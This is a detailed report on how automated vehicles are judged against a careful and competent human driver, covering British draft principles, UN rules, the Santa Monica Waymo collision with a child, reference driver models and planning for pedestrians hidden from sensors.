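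Under Principle 7, vehicles should interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision, and be considerate around pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people. This duty is less strict than the German one, which requires drivers to rule out danger. Under Principle 6, vehicles should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. A fleet that injured more cyclists would not satisfy this principle, even if it saved so many car passengers that the average risk fell.

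Principle 10 concerns the territory where a vehicle will operate. Any humans a developer uses for comparison or as a source of data must come from comparable places and circumstances. They must also be sufficiently representative of drivers in Great Britain who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey the traffic rules.

That filter would remove drunk drivers and drivers looking at their phones, but it would not necessarily select people who anticipate well. *Automated vehicles* (2025), by the British charity the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, defines a careful driver as attentive, unimpaired and law-abiding, and a competent one as someone who spots hazards early, anticipates what others will do and adjusts. Principle 10 covers roughly the careful half. The novices in the Massachusetts simulator were sober and had their eyes on the road, but nearly all failed to look past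 the truck. A developer could argue that recordings of such drivers met principle 10, unless the regulator took "traffic rules" to include the Highway Code's advice to slow down for pedestrians. Under principle 1, the vehicles themselves are expected to follow the Code.

### The United Nations regulation

Britain is also trying to match an international standard, a regulation on automated driving systems developed by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. The regulation's general requirement is that an automated vehicle should be no less safe than a "competent and careful human driver". It was still awaiting adoption when the Department for Transport published its draft, and the department expected it to come into force in early 2027 if adopted.

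Much of the regulation covers how a manufacturer demonstrates this. Manufacturers would need a system for managing safety, including monitoring vehicles in service, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. Authorities would also evaluate the manufacturer's test methods. Britain would check vehicles against these requirements at type approval, when an authority certifies a design, and would also apply its own self-driving test.

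### Is the standard too low, or too vague?

The Act allows the government to require safety "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent humans, but the draft uses only "equivalent". The department's reasons are partly practical. Nobody has defined what "higher than careful and competent" would mean, and companies told the department that they could not measure it. A higher British standard might also add requirements beyond the United Nations ones, slow authorisation and so delay the safety benefits that the department expects.

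The department expects benefits because careful drivers are safer than average ones, so vehicles that match them should reduce injuries. It also cites Waymo research covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, which reported 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer with cyclists than human drivers would have had. The department acknowledges that these figures come from one operator in another country, and it treats them as a comparison with average drivers. They are evidence that delaying automated vehicles would mean more injuries, but they don't show that the vehicles were at least as safe as a careful driver.

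RoSPA thinks the standard is too low. In its answer to an earlier call for evidence, it argued that careful human driving should be "a floor, not a ceiling", because even careful people have lapses, while machines have better sensors and no lapses in attention. The draft also describes the standard as a minimum, but the two sides disagree about whether a vehicle that only just meets it should be allowed on the road. DG Cities found, in survey research cited by the department, that a higher standard could significantly increase support for automated vehicles, so the public may side with RoSPA.

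The argument that a higher standard is undefined is weaker than it looks, because the Department for Transport concedes that its call for evidence produced no clear definition of "careful and competent" either. *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), published by the department, calls the phrase the legal benchmark for whether a human is driving safely, and RoSPA notes that courts use it for offences such as careless driving. But people in the department's workshops often found it ambiguous, and some suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar benchmark for automated lane keeping, based on a driver good enough to train as an examiner.

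Some respondents proposed a numerical target instead, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance equal to the safest few per cent of them. The Department for Transport rejected this for now because early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, collision rates vary between types of road, and collision counts come too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. These are good reasons not to rely on collisions before deployment, but regulators could still measure behaviour, such as how fast a vehicle passes a stopped school bus, without waiting for injuries. For vehicles already on the road, RoSPA similarly suggests compulsory reporting of near misses, so that regulators can see a pattern before anyone is hurt.

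The department prefers a list of behaviours, and reasons that if each vehicle behaves as a careful and competent driver would, the fleet will be as safe as such a driver. That requires someone to decide how such a driver would behave on a particular street. Chan v Peters could be cited to defend a vehicle that passes an ordinary school at 25 mph while lessons are in progress and nobody is visible. RoSPA could reply that a machine able to calculate that it would hit a child at that speed should slow down anyway. The word "proactively" in Principle 3 supports RoSPA's position, but the principle doesn't specify a speed at which the regulator should refuse a vehicle.

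## Would a careful driver have avoided the child in Santa Monica?

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. American investigators now face the question of how fast a careful driver would have been going before she appeared. Lord Tyre had to decide the same question in the case of the Scottish school minibus.

### The collision

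The fullest official account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*, a preliminary report that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published on 3 March 2026. The NTSB investigates transport accidents in the United States. For this report, the NTSB had video from a school security camera and from the car.

At about 8.30 in the morning, the car was empty, having just let out a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school, on Pearl Street. It turned left into 24th Street and drove north. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the junction it had just left. The girl got out of the fifth by the right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car. She moved towards the front of her vehicle and quickly crossed the road through the gap between it and the large SUV ahead, a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car was doing 17 mph (27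 km/h). It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The road was dry and visibility was good.

The collision happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of another school zone with a 15 mph limit. Before braking, the car was travelling at 17 mph, which was 8 mph below the limit where it hit the child and 2 mph above the limit in the zone it had just left. It may still have obeyed the lower limit, because gentle acceleration of less than 1 m/s² would have taken it from 15 to 17 mph in the distance available before it had to brake. The NTSB has not published the car's speed inside the 15 mph zone.

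A second agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls. It opened an investigation on 28 January. According to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and other children, a crossing guard and several other double-parked vehicles were nearby. In the NTSB's account, the SUV was instead waiting in a queue at a stop sign.

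The difference affects what a driver should have expected. A vehicle double-parked outside a school has probably stopped to let someone out, whereas passengers in cars queuing at a stop sign usually stay inside. But at 8.30 on a school morning, such a queue is likely to include parents with children ready to get out. The NTSB's version is probably more accurate, because NHTSA wrote its summary within days of the collision, after receiving Waymo's mandatory report.

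The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports that, according to Santa Monica police, the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard. Where she crossed may matter for deciding who was at fault, but it matters less for deciding how a careful driver would have approached, because children often cross in the wrong place.

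NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It is also examining how Waymo's software is meant to behave around schools and whether it obeys posted speed limits. The agency asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones, children and groups of children. It also requested video of the 30 seconds before contact, the software's planned paths and its predictions for other road users. Those records could show whether the software had chosen a lower speed because of the school or was still accelerating after the turn. All the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

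Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion. The NTSB still described its account as preliminary in September 2026. On 9 November, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) mentioned NHTSA's January investigation without giving an outcome. The article mainly covered a separate inquiry into whether a Waymo software update had stopped its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the recorded violations happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update.

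### How a reference driver model works

Engineers can estimate what a human would have done by replaying a collision in simulation with a reference driver model in control. They start with a recording of how everyone moved. They keep the other road user's path and the vehicle's speed before it responded, but remove the vehicle's response. The model then determines when the conflict began, waits for its response time to pass, and brakes or steers. If the simulated vehicle avoids the other road user, the engineers class the collision as preventable by a human. Otherwise, they can compare the simulated impact speed with the actual one.

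UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, contains two such models of a "competent and careful" driver. Manufacturers and authorities can use them as guidance on which collisions an automated vehicle should avoid when another vehicle cuts in, or when the vehicle ahead brakes or changes lane and reveals something slower. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) explains how each model responds to a cut-in.

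The first model treats sideways movements as normal until the other vehicle is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Even then, it brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is less than 2 seconds. Its deceleration builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s². The regulation gives no reasons for these figures.

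The second model uses fuzzy logic, which allows for degrees of danger between "safe" and "unsafe". It checks whether the other vehicle's predicted path may cross its own, then calculates two scores from 0 to 1. The proactive score measures how far the vehicle departs from defensive driving, and the critical score measures how close it is to an unavoidable emergency. While the critical score is zero, the model brakes in proportion to the proactive score, up to a comfortable 4 m/s². If the critical score is above zero, it can brake at up to 6 m/s².

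*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), the paper that proposed adding the fuzzy model to the regulation, explains why. Earlier models either did nothing or braked fully, but defensive drivers slow gently in advance to avoid emergencies. The researchers compared the models on motorway scenarios and found that far fewer collisions counted as unpreventable when they allowed for anticipation. The fuzzy model's anticipation is still limited because it responds to the movements of a visible vehicle, so it would not slow down for an empty gap between two stationary cars.

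### Testing the models against real drivers

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving on public roads. In each, another vehicle cut in abruptly and the volunteer, who was not recorded as distracted, braked in time. The researchers removed the volunteer's braking, held the car at a constant speed and let each model take over. If nobody had reacted, 24 of the 38 near-crashes would have been crashes.

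The first model braked in 34 of the 38 events and crashed in three. It braked later than the human in 27 events, and its median delay was half a second. In all three crashes the other vehicle was moving sideways fairly fast, but the model waits the same 1.15 seconds however fast the cut-in is. The fuzzy model never crashed. It braked earlier than the human in 28 events, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds earlier, and once it braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

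Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model is not competent and careful and that the second, the fuzzy model, seems overly careful. Their case against the first is stronger. Two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and the researchers think the group was about average or somewhat less safe than average, so a model that crashes where these drivers stopped is a poor stand-in for a careful driver. But if they were only average, a careful driver should have braked earlier than they did, so braking early does not in itself count against the fuzzy model. The more serious problem is that it brakes when a vehicle drifts normally within a neighbouring lane. It may therefore avoid a crash in a later cut-in that no human could have avoided, and the regulator would then expect too much of the automated vehicle.

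The sample also leaves out many of the drivers who anticipate best. The recording study found near-crashes mainly by looking for harsh braking or swerving, and a driver who saw the cut-in coming and eased off the accelerator would usually not have triggered that search. A model fitted to near-crash records would therefore be based mostly on drivers who had to react.

### Waymo's attentive driver

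Waymo judges how its software responds to surprising actions by other road users against its own reference driver model, NIEON, which represents a non-impaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Kusano, Beatty and colleagues acknowledge that no real driver performs at this level all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away to adjust a control or reach for something. The model also has an advantage over real people in choosing a manoeuvre, because Waymo simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result.

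NIEON has no single response time. It responds according to how surprising the event is and how quickly the surprise develops, so it can react sooner to an abrupt move than to a gradual one. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, describe several ways to measure surprise. The simplest is

S = −log P

where P is the probability that the observer had given to what then happened. With natural logarithms, a driver who had put the chance of a child stepping out at 1 in 1,000 scores 6.9 when it happens, while one who had put it at 1 in 20 scores 3.0. How surprising an event is therefore depends on what the driver expected, and a careful driver outside a school expects children to step out.

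Waymo published its account of the collision on 28 January. It said the car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph according to its "peer-reviewed model", presumably NIEON (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*). Waymo also said the software detected her as soon as she began to emerge (quoted in Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The NTSB confirms the 17 mph but has not given an impact speed, so the 6 mph and 14 mph figures come only from Waymo.

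If they are right, the faster reaction benefited the girl, because a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph. Assuming both drivers brake at a constant 7 m/s², the modelled human started braking only about 0.3 seconds after the car.

NIEON is a fairly strict test of reactions, and the car would have compared even better with a less demanding driver model. At 17 mph, a driver with the fixed delays of the first Regulation 157 model travels 8.7 metres before the brakes begin to act, and would probably have hit the girl at full speed. That model was not designed for pedestrians, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on which driver model the engineers choose.

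It is also uncertain when the conflict began. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, partly to show what the child was doing before she emerged. If an attentive person could have seen a door opening or a head moving behind the bonnet, the modelled human should have started responding earlier.

### Koopman's objection

Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, accepts that models like NIEON are useful but argues that they start too late, because they measure what happens once the child is visible and not whether the car should already have been driving more cautiously. He calls the danger that a driver can infer from the surroundings "contextual risk". In his view, a child appearing between vehicles during school drop-off is foreseeable, and calling it sudden does not excuse a driver who failed to prepare for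 it.

Koopman makes the same argument about a collision six days earlier, in which a robotaxi from another company, Zoox, hit a car door as someone opened it. Zoox said the contact was unavoidable. Koopman argues that if the other car had just parked on a busy shopping street, a careful driver might have expected the door to open and slowed down or moved over. He acknowledges that he does not know whether that was the case.

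The objection is right that the model leaves out the choice of approach speed. The modelled human starts at the car's own approach speed, so a car could pass a school at 30 mph and still outperform the modelled human by braking a little sooner.

Koopman's case against this car is weaker. He wrote before the NTSB published its account and relied on NHTSA's description of double-parked vehicles. He also contrasts the careful driver with a robot that drives at the posted limit until a collision is imminent, but this car was driving well below the limit. In a footnote, he concedes that nobody outside the company knew whether the car had adapted its driving to the school. He thinks Waymo should get no credit for caution it has not claimed, which is reasonable when judging a press statement but does not show what the software was doing.

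### How much slower would have been enough?

Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of the speed from which the car would have stopped in time. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. Waymo's car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before contact, so the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253. Braking from the same point, it would have stopped short of the girl from any speed below √253, or about 15.9 mph. The modelled human starts braking closer to her and slows only from 17 mph to 14 mph. The fall is then 17² − 14² = 93, so the highest safe speed is √93, or about 9.6 mph.

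On these assumptions, the automated car would have avoided the child if it had been going only about 1 mph slower. At 15 mph, the speed limit on the stretch it had just left, it would have stopped about 40 centimetres short of the child if it braked at 7 m/s².

The calculation leaves out the time brakes take to reach full force, which matters when the whole stop lasts less than a second. It also leaves out that a slower driver travels less far while reacting, and so starts to brake further from the child. The table gives the highest approach speed from which each driver would have stopped in time, first without these corrections and then with each one made separately. The last row assumes that the car took 0.2 seconds to respond, which makes the human's response time about 0.5 seconds.

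| Assumption | Waymo's car | Attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| Same braking point, constant braking | 15.9 mph | 9.6 mph |
| Same braking point, deceleration builds up over 0.6 s to 7.6 m/s² | 16.2 mph | 11.8 mph |
| Child appears at the same distance, constant braking at 7 m/s² | 16.1 mph | 12.7 mph |

The corrections hardly affect the result for the car but make a large difference for the human. Depending on the assumptions, an attentive person approaching at 15 mph would have hit the girl at 10 to 11.5 mph, which is faster than Waymo's car apparently hit her, even though the car approached at a higher speed. But a careful driver would probably also have had a foot over the brake. If that saved 0.2 seconds, the impact speed would have been less than 3 mph on the assumptions in the last row.

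The calculation also leaves out the girl's own movement. The queue was on the car's left and the contact was near its right headlight, so she had already crossed most of the car's width. Over 40 feet, a car at 15 mph takes about 0.2 seconds longer than one at 17 mph, and a child running at 3 metres per second covers about 60 centimetres in that time. She might have got clear even if the slower car had not stopped. Lord Tyre used similar reasoning in Jackson. But a longer wait at the stop sign would also have given her that extra time, so the argument comes close to the "coincidence of location" fallacy.

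### Was 17 mph careful?

Waymo has a good reply to Koopman. After almost any collision, someone can work out a speed that would have prevented it, but a driver has to choose a speed without knowing which gap a child will come through. The car was going 17 mph, 8 mph below the limit, which looks cautious beside the 25 mph that British judges accepted in AB v Main and Chan v Peters.

Starting the modelled human at 17 mph may make human drivers look better than they are. Riggs, who directs the Autonomous Vehicles and the City Initiative at the University of San Francisco, told KQED in *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people driving through school zones. Under the simple braking assumptions, an attentive human approaching at 25 mph would have hit the girl at about 23 mph. If many people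 drive down 24th Street at that speed, replacing them with Waymo's cars would make the street safer for children.

That reply holds up well if the standard is an average driver, but less well if it is a careful one. The British speeds come from liability cases, whereas the Road Safety Foundation's experts chose 10 mph around schools. The 15 mph limit a few metres back had to end somewhere, but a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off is no less likely to hide a child 12 metres further on. A careful driver who noticed the queue could reasonably have stayed at 15 mph or less until past the last vehicle, which would have added a second or two to the trip.

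A careful driver would probably have avoided the girl at 12 or 13 mph, and possibly at 15 mph with a foot over the brake. At 15 mph with ordinary readiness, a human would probably have hit her unless the delay let her get across first. Waymo's car, with its faster reactions, would probably have stopped from 15 mph. The company and its critic can therefore both be right. The car may have reacted better than an attentive human would have and still have been going slightly too fast for the situation.

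Koopman also suggested to Axios that a careful driver might have taken another route. Models that start on 24th Street don't include that option. A company that directs a whole fleet could reroute its cars systematically. The Austin school district has already asked Waymo to stop operating there while children travel to and from school, because its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses.

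### Can active inference fill the gap?

A newer kind of driver model may be able to represent both caution before a conflict and reactions during one. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Delft University of Technology and Waymo. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer. A driver expects to make progress along a lane without hitting anything, and changes plan when that starts to look unlikely.

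The model first estimates the other vehicle's distance and speed from how large it looks and how quickly its image grows, as a human eye would. It then generates many possible paths for that vehicle. As long as the other driver obeys the rules, the model gives more weight to paths that continue to obey them. At each step it adds up evidence that its current plan is unsuitable, and once the total reaches a threshold it works out a new one. It favours plans that keep to a desired speed, stay in the lane and avoid harsh braking or steering, and those that prevent or soften a collision. It also tries to keep a safety margin to avoid situations where a collision could become unavoidable.

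The safety margin is most relevant to anticipatory caution because it gives the modelled driver a reason to slow down before anything has gone wrong. The theory also assigns value to actions that reduce uncertainty, and Schumann and colleagues cite earlier work that used it to model how drivers deal with occlusions. In principle, such a model could approach a hidden gap slowly because of the uncertainty about what is there.

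The 2025 study did not test that. Its three scenarios were a vehicle braking ahead, an oncoming vehicle crossing into the driver's lane, and a vehicle turning into the driver's path at a junction. None included pedestrians, and the researchers expected the search for information to matter little in these emergencies. They adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in the first two scenarios, then reproduced results from a Canadian simulator study of the third without changing the settings. This is good evidence that one model can describe human reactions in different kinds of conflict. Neither Regulation 157 model has been shown to do this.

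The model's assumptions would need to change for a school street. Its preference for rule-abiding paths stops it from braking for every car in the next lane, a problem that the fuzzy model has. But Austrian law forbids drivers to assume that children will obey the rules until they visibly break them. Developers would need to give the model a different set of likely paths for children, including paths that begin behind a parked or queuing car.

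They would also have to choose the desired speed and the size of the safety margin. If they fitted these to ordinary drivers, the model might pass the queue on 24th Street at 25 mph and then react to the girl very realistically. To represent a careful driver, they would need recordings of people who slow down outside schools before a child appears.

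## How can a car slow down for a person it cannot see?

Many planners add a phantom road user, a hypothetical pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle that may be in an area hidden from the sensors, and leave room for it. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes three collisions in which another vehicle had blocked a Waymo car's view. In one, in San Francisco in February 2024, the car hit a cyclist who had been behind a delivery truck.

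### From a hidden area to a speed

The planner first works out which parts of the street its sensors can't see. *OA-MPC* (2022), a method for mobile robots, does this with a laser scanner or a depth camera, and assumes that anyone who might come out of the unseen area starts at its edge. The size of that area depends heavily on where the sensors are mounted. A sensor on the roof may see over the bonnet of a small car but not over a camper van, while one on the front corner sees into the gap beyond the van sooner than one behind the windscreen.

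Next, the planner places a phantom where a hidden person could reach the car's path soonest, usually at the near corner of the gap. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) sets the phantom back from the corner by half a body width, because anyone closer would be partly visible.

The planner also has to allow for the phantom moving. It can do this with a reachable set, which contains every place the phantom could get to within a given time. For a pedestrian who may walk in any direction, this is a circle whose radius grows at their top speed, so someone with a top speed of 1.6 m/s could be anywhere within 1.6 metres after one second. Some planners also give each place a probability.

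Finally, the planner chooses a speed and a position in the lane from which the car could still avoid the phantom. It repeats the whole calculation several times a second as the view changes. Some methods also use earlier views. If both ends of a hedge have stayed in view for ten seconds and nobody has come out, the car can rule out a fast-moving cyclist behind the hedge. This helps less with pedestrians, because a child can stand behind a van for minutes.

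### The highest speed that allows a stop

Suppose that the nearest place where someone could appear in the car's path is s metres ahead. Using the stopping-distance formula, the car can stop in time if

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ s

Multiplying by 2a and collecting the terms gives v² + 2atv − 2as ≤ 0. The positive root of this quadratic is the speed limit:

v = a(−t + √(t² + 2s/a))

Graubohm and colleagues use the same limit in a slightly different form. With s = 5 metres and a = 7 m/s², it gives the two speeds mentioned earlier. For a machine that responds in 0.2 seconds, the limit is 7 × (−0.2 + √1.47) = 7.1 m/s, or about 25 km/h, and for a person who needs one second, it is 7 × (−1 + √2.43) = 3.9 m/s, or 14 km/h.

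A developer can use the machine's faster response to let the car travel at 25 km/h, which leaves no margin, or keep it to the human's 14 km/h, at which it stops in 1.9 metres and has 3.1 metres left over. If low sun delays detection of the child by half a second, the car travelling at 14 km/h still stops more than a metre short, but at 25 km/h it covers almost all of the 5 metres before it brakes and hits the child at close to full speed. A car designed to cope with that delay could travel at 17 km/h, which is still faster than the human.

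### Why the position in the lane matters

The formula assumes that the child is in the car's path as soon as the sensors can see them. But the child has to get there first, and the time this takes is the distance from the hiding place to the car's path divided by the child's speed. If the front of the car will pass before then, the child can't step in front of it. Graubohm and colleagues therefore apply the limit only while a pedestrian could still reach the car's path before the front of the car passes.

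Their two conditions lead to a simple result for a car at a steady speed. The hardest case is when the car and the child would arrive together, which means that the car is v·T metres away when the child starts moving. To stop within that distance, the car needs v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ v·T, or

v ≤ 2a(T − t)

The table applies this with a = 7 m/s² and compares a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s with a child running at 10 km/h. Graubohm and colleagues note that even young children can reach that speed.

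| Distance from hiding place to car's path | Walking, t = 1 s | Walking, t = 0.2 s | Running, t = 1 s | Running, t = 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | none | 21 km/h | none | 8 km/h |
| 2 m | 13 km/h | 53 km/h | none | 26 km/h |
| 3 m | 44 km/h | 84 km/h | 4 km/h | 44 km/h |

"None" means that no steady speed is slow enough, so the car has to keep slowing as it nears the gap. If a running child starts 1 metre from the car's path, moving out by another metre lets the car pass at more than three times the speed. Moving out would often be better than slowing down, but oncoming traffic or a narrow street may rule it out. The table does not cover a child who runs into the side of the car, which can happen even if the car has stopped.

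### Why worst-case planning crawls

As the car approaches a gap it can't see into, the distance s shrinks towards zero, and so does the permitted speed. Half a metre from the gap, a car with a one-second response time must stay below 2 km/h. The limit lifts only when a sensor can see into the gap or the car is certain to pass before anyone could get out. The same limit then applies at the next parked car.

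Graubohm and colleagues simulated a car allowing for hidden pedestrians as it passed three camper vans in a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit. Oncoming traffic left it 32.5 centimetres from the vans. They assumed walking pedestrians, a one-second response and braking at 6.5 m/s². Without any allowance for hidden people, the car covered the stretch in 16.8 seconds. With that allowance, it took 29.1 seconds and slowed to below walking pace at each gap. When they assumed slow reactions, black ice and sprinting pedestrians, the trip took 76 seconds, and the lowest permitted speed was less than a centimetre per second.

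Graubohm and colleagues deliberately chose a difficult case, and smaller parked vehicles would have slowed the car less. But even on the 29-second trip, the car could have hit a child running faster than the assumed 1.6 m/s, or someone jumping out of one of the vans. They conclude that cities must either stop people from stepping out right beside moving traffic, for example by changing the street, or accept that some of these collisions will happen. They think the public should make that choice rather than developers.

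The worst-case limit is the same at midnight as at school drop-off, because it is set as if someone were about to run out of every gap. Planners can also reduce the delay by relaxing this limit, either by narrowing what the hypothetical hidden person may do or by estimating how likely it is that someone is there.

### Guarantees from reachable sets

Planners that use reachable sets look for a manoeuvre that avoids every place a hidden road user could be. If they find one, they can guarantee no collision as long as their assumptions about the hidden road user are true. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer described an early version in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018). It prevented every collision in three simulated intersection scenarios, and they judged that the car still moved through traffic fast enough.

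Nyberg and colleagues tried to make such a planner smoother. Their method builds a tree of possible speed profiles and keeps only those that would still let the car brake to a stop without entering any place a hidden road user might occupy. From these, it chooses the one that works best if nobody appears.

They tested this on a simulated road with a crest. The car started at 14 m/s (50 km/h) with a target of 15 m/s, and its view ahead shrank from 50 metres to 15. In one run, a stationary vehicle was waiting out of sight, and in another the road was clear. They compared three versions of the planner:

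- A planner that ignored hidden vehicles kept close to the target speed and could not stop in time.
- The same planner with a safety filter, which overrides an unsafe plan, drove normally for 2 seconds and then braked as hard as it could, whether or not anything was there. When the road was clear, it accelerated rapidly until the filter stopped it again.
- The new planner slowed down early, so the filter never had to step in, and it stopped in time for the hidden vehicle.

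The second version satisfies the worst-case limit, but a careful driver would not drive like that. The comparison shows that a planner has to account for hidden road users when it chooses its speed. If a separate check does this afterwards, the car may be safe but it will lurch. With their braking limit of 5 m/s² and a 0.2-second delay, the formula above allows about 41 km/h when the view is 15 metres, so the car only needed to slow down modestly on this road.

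Nyberg and colleagues tested only one lane, with no pedestrians, and assumed that the sensors detect everything in view. More importantly for children, the guarantee covers only hidden road users who obey traffic rules. The method uses those rules to shrink the reachable sets, because otherwise the car would have to allow for almost anything. A child who runs out between two cars may be outside the set.

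### Estimating the risk instead

A planner can also slow down in proportion to the risk. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a planner that gives phantom road users a simple probability distribution of positions and speeds, calculates how likely they are to reach the car's path, and turns the result into a speed limit. In simulated intersections, the car took 1.48 times as long to cross as a car that ignored hidden road users. In the most favourable case, the average collision rate fell by a factor of 6.14. The benefit on a real street would depend on how often hidden people emerge there.

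*Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) reports a test more like the school street, in which a pedestrian came out from between two parked cars. The planner used a risk field, a map of how dangerous each nearby place is, and kept track of what might be in the gap. By the time the sensors detected the pedestrian 6.5 metres ahead, the car had already slowed by 65 per cent. A planner without this tracking swerved and missed the pedestrian by 30 centimetres.

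This clearly demonstrates anticipatory caution, but the planner's top speed for a hidden pedestrian was set at 0.84 m/s. That is about half the walking speed Graubohm and colleagues used and less than a third of a child's running speed. The car would have had to slow down more, or sooner, to allow for a running child.

Other researchers treat the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The planner cannot observe the full state of the world, so it assigns a probability to each possibility, such as "a child is behind the van" or "nobody is there". It updates these probabilities as new observations arrive and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) describes a POMDP that Thornton developed for pedestrian crossings. Its reward is the sum of terms for legality,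 safety, efficiency and smoothness. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019), by Schratter, Bouton and colleagues, applies the approach to hidden pedestrians and evaluates it together with automatic emergency braking.

A POMDP can take account of what the car will learn later. For example, edging towards the centre line may be worth a small delay if it opens up a view behind the van. Zhang and Fisac call this "active perception" in *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021). The drawback is that there are too many possible futures to compute, so real-time planners examine a random sample. A child running out from behind a van is a rare event, and Nyberg and colleagues point out that such samples handle rare events badly.

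### Learned risk and driver models

Developers can train a model to estimate how risky a hidden area is instead of specifying the risk themselves. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (Jia, Su and colleagues, 2026) does this by combining a model of how risk varies over space and time with a generator that creates difficult traffic scenarios. The generator uses diffusion, a technique that turns random noise into realistic examples. These invented scenarios can make up for the small number of hidden children in ordinary recordings, but developers can't use them to estimate how often children really step out, because they decide how many difficult scenarios the generator produces.

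A model can also represent how a driver who anticipated the danger would act. *Intersection Warning System for Occlusion Risks using Relational Local Dynamic Maps* (2023) uses this idea to warn human drivers. In one simulation, the driver approached a hidden side road with priority and did not slow down. The system classified this as a sign that the driver was ignoring the hazard and gave a warning about 3 seconds before a possible crash.

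At one point in the simulation, however, the car could avoid the danger more easily by accelerating to 17 m/s (61 km/h) than by braking, even though the speed limit in town was 50 km/h. A planner that minimised only the chance of meeting the phantom might therefore speed up past blind corners. If a real person then stepped out slightly earlier than the modelled phantom, the higher speed would make the collision much worse. Developers can prevent this by making the planner obey the speed limit and account for the severity of a collision as well as its probability.

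### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

All of these planners depend on assumptions about what a hidden person might do, and several groups have tried to agree on those assumptions. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driving-technology company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents RSS as a mathematical version of the legal duty of care. RSS defines when two road users are dangerously close and how each must then respond, usually by braking. If they collide, RSS holds responsible the one that failed to respond as required.

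RSS defines a hidden road user's exposure time as the first moment when nothing blocks the line between them and the car. *OnCue* (2026), a method for generating test scenarios with hidden road users, offers one way to apply this definition. It counts a road user as exposed when a sensor 2.3 metres above the ground has a clear line to any part of them, within 80 metres, for three video frames in a row.

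Before the exposure time, the car must assume that any hidden position may contain a road user moving at any speed, unless that would be an "unreasonable situation". One such situation is a hidden road user moving faster than a set limit, which can depend on the place on the map, who has priority and other features of the scene. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues need this exception because without it a car could never pull out past a building that might hide a very fast vehicle.

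The paper treats a child behind a parked car the same way. The automated car can assume that the hidden pedestrian "will not perform a cut-in". Read literally, this lets it pass the parked car without slowing down much, and it isn't responsible if a child runs out. The paper's proof that no collisions happen if everyone follows the rules doesn't cover a six-year-old who chases a ball into the road.

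Some of Mobileye's later material is stricter. According to Graubohm and colleagues, a 2018 Mobileye document sets two conditions for clearing a car of responsibility when it hits a pedestrian who came out of an occlusion. The car must stop accelerating at the exposure time, and from then until the collision its average speed must be lower than the pedestrian's. If a child walks out at 5 km/h, the car must average less than that. A car that brakes steadily almost to a standstill averages about half its initial speed, so it would have to approach at no more than about 10 km/h, even if it responded instantly.

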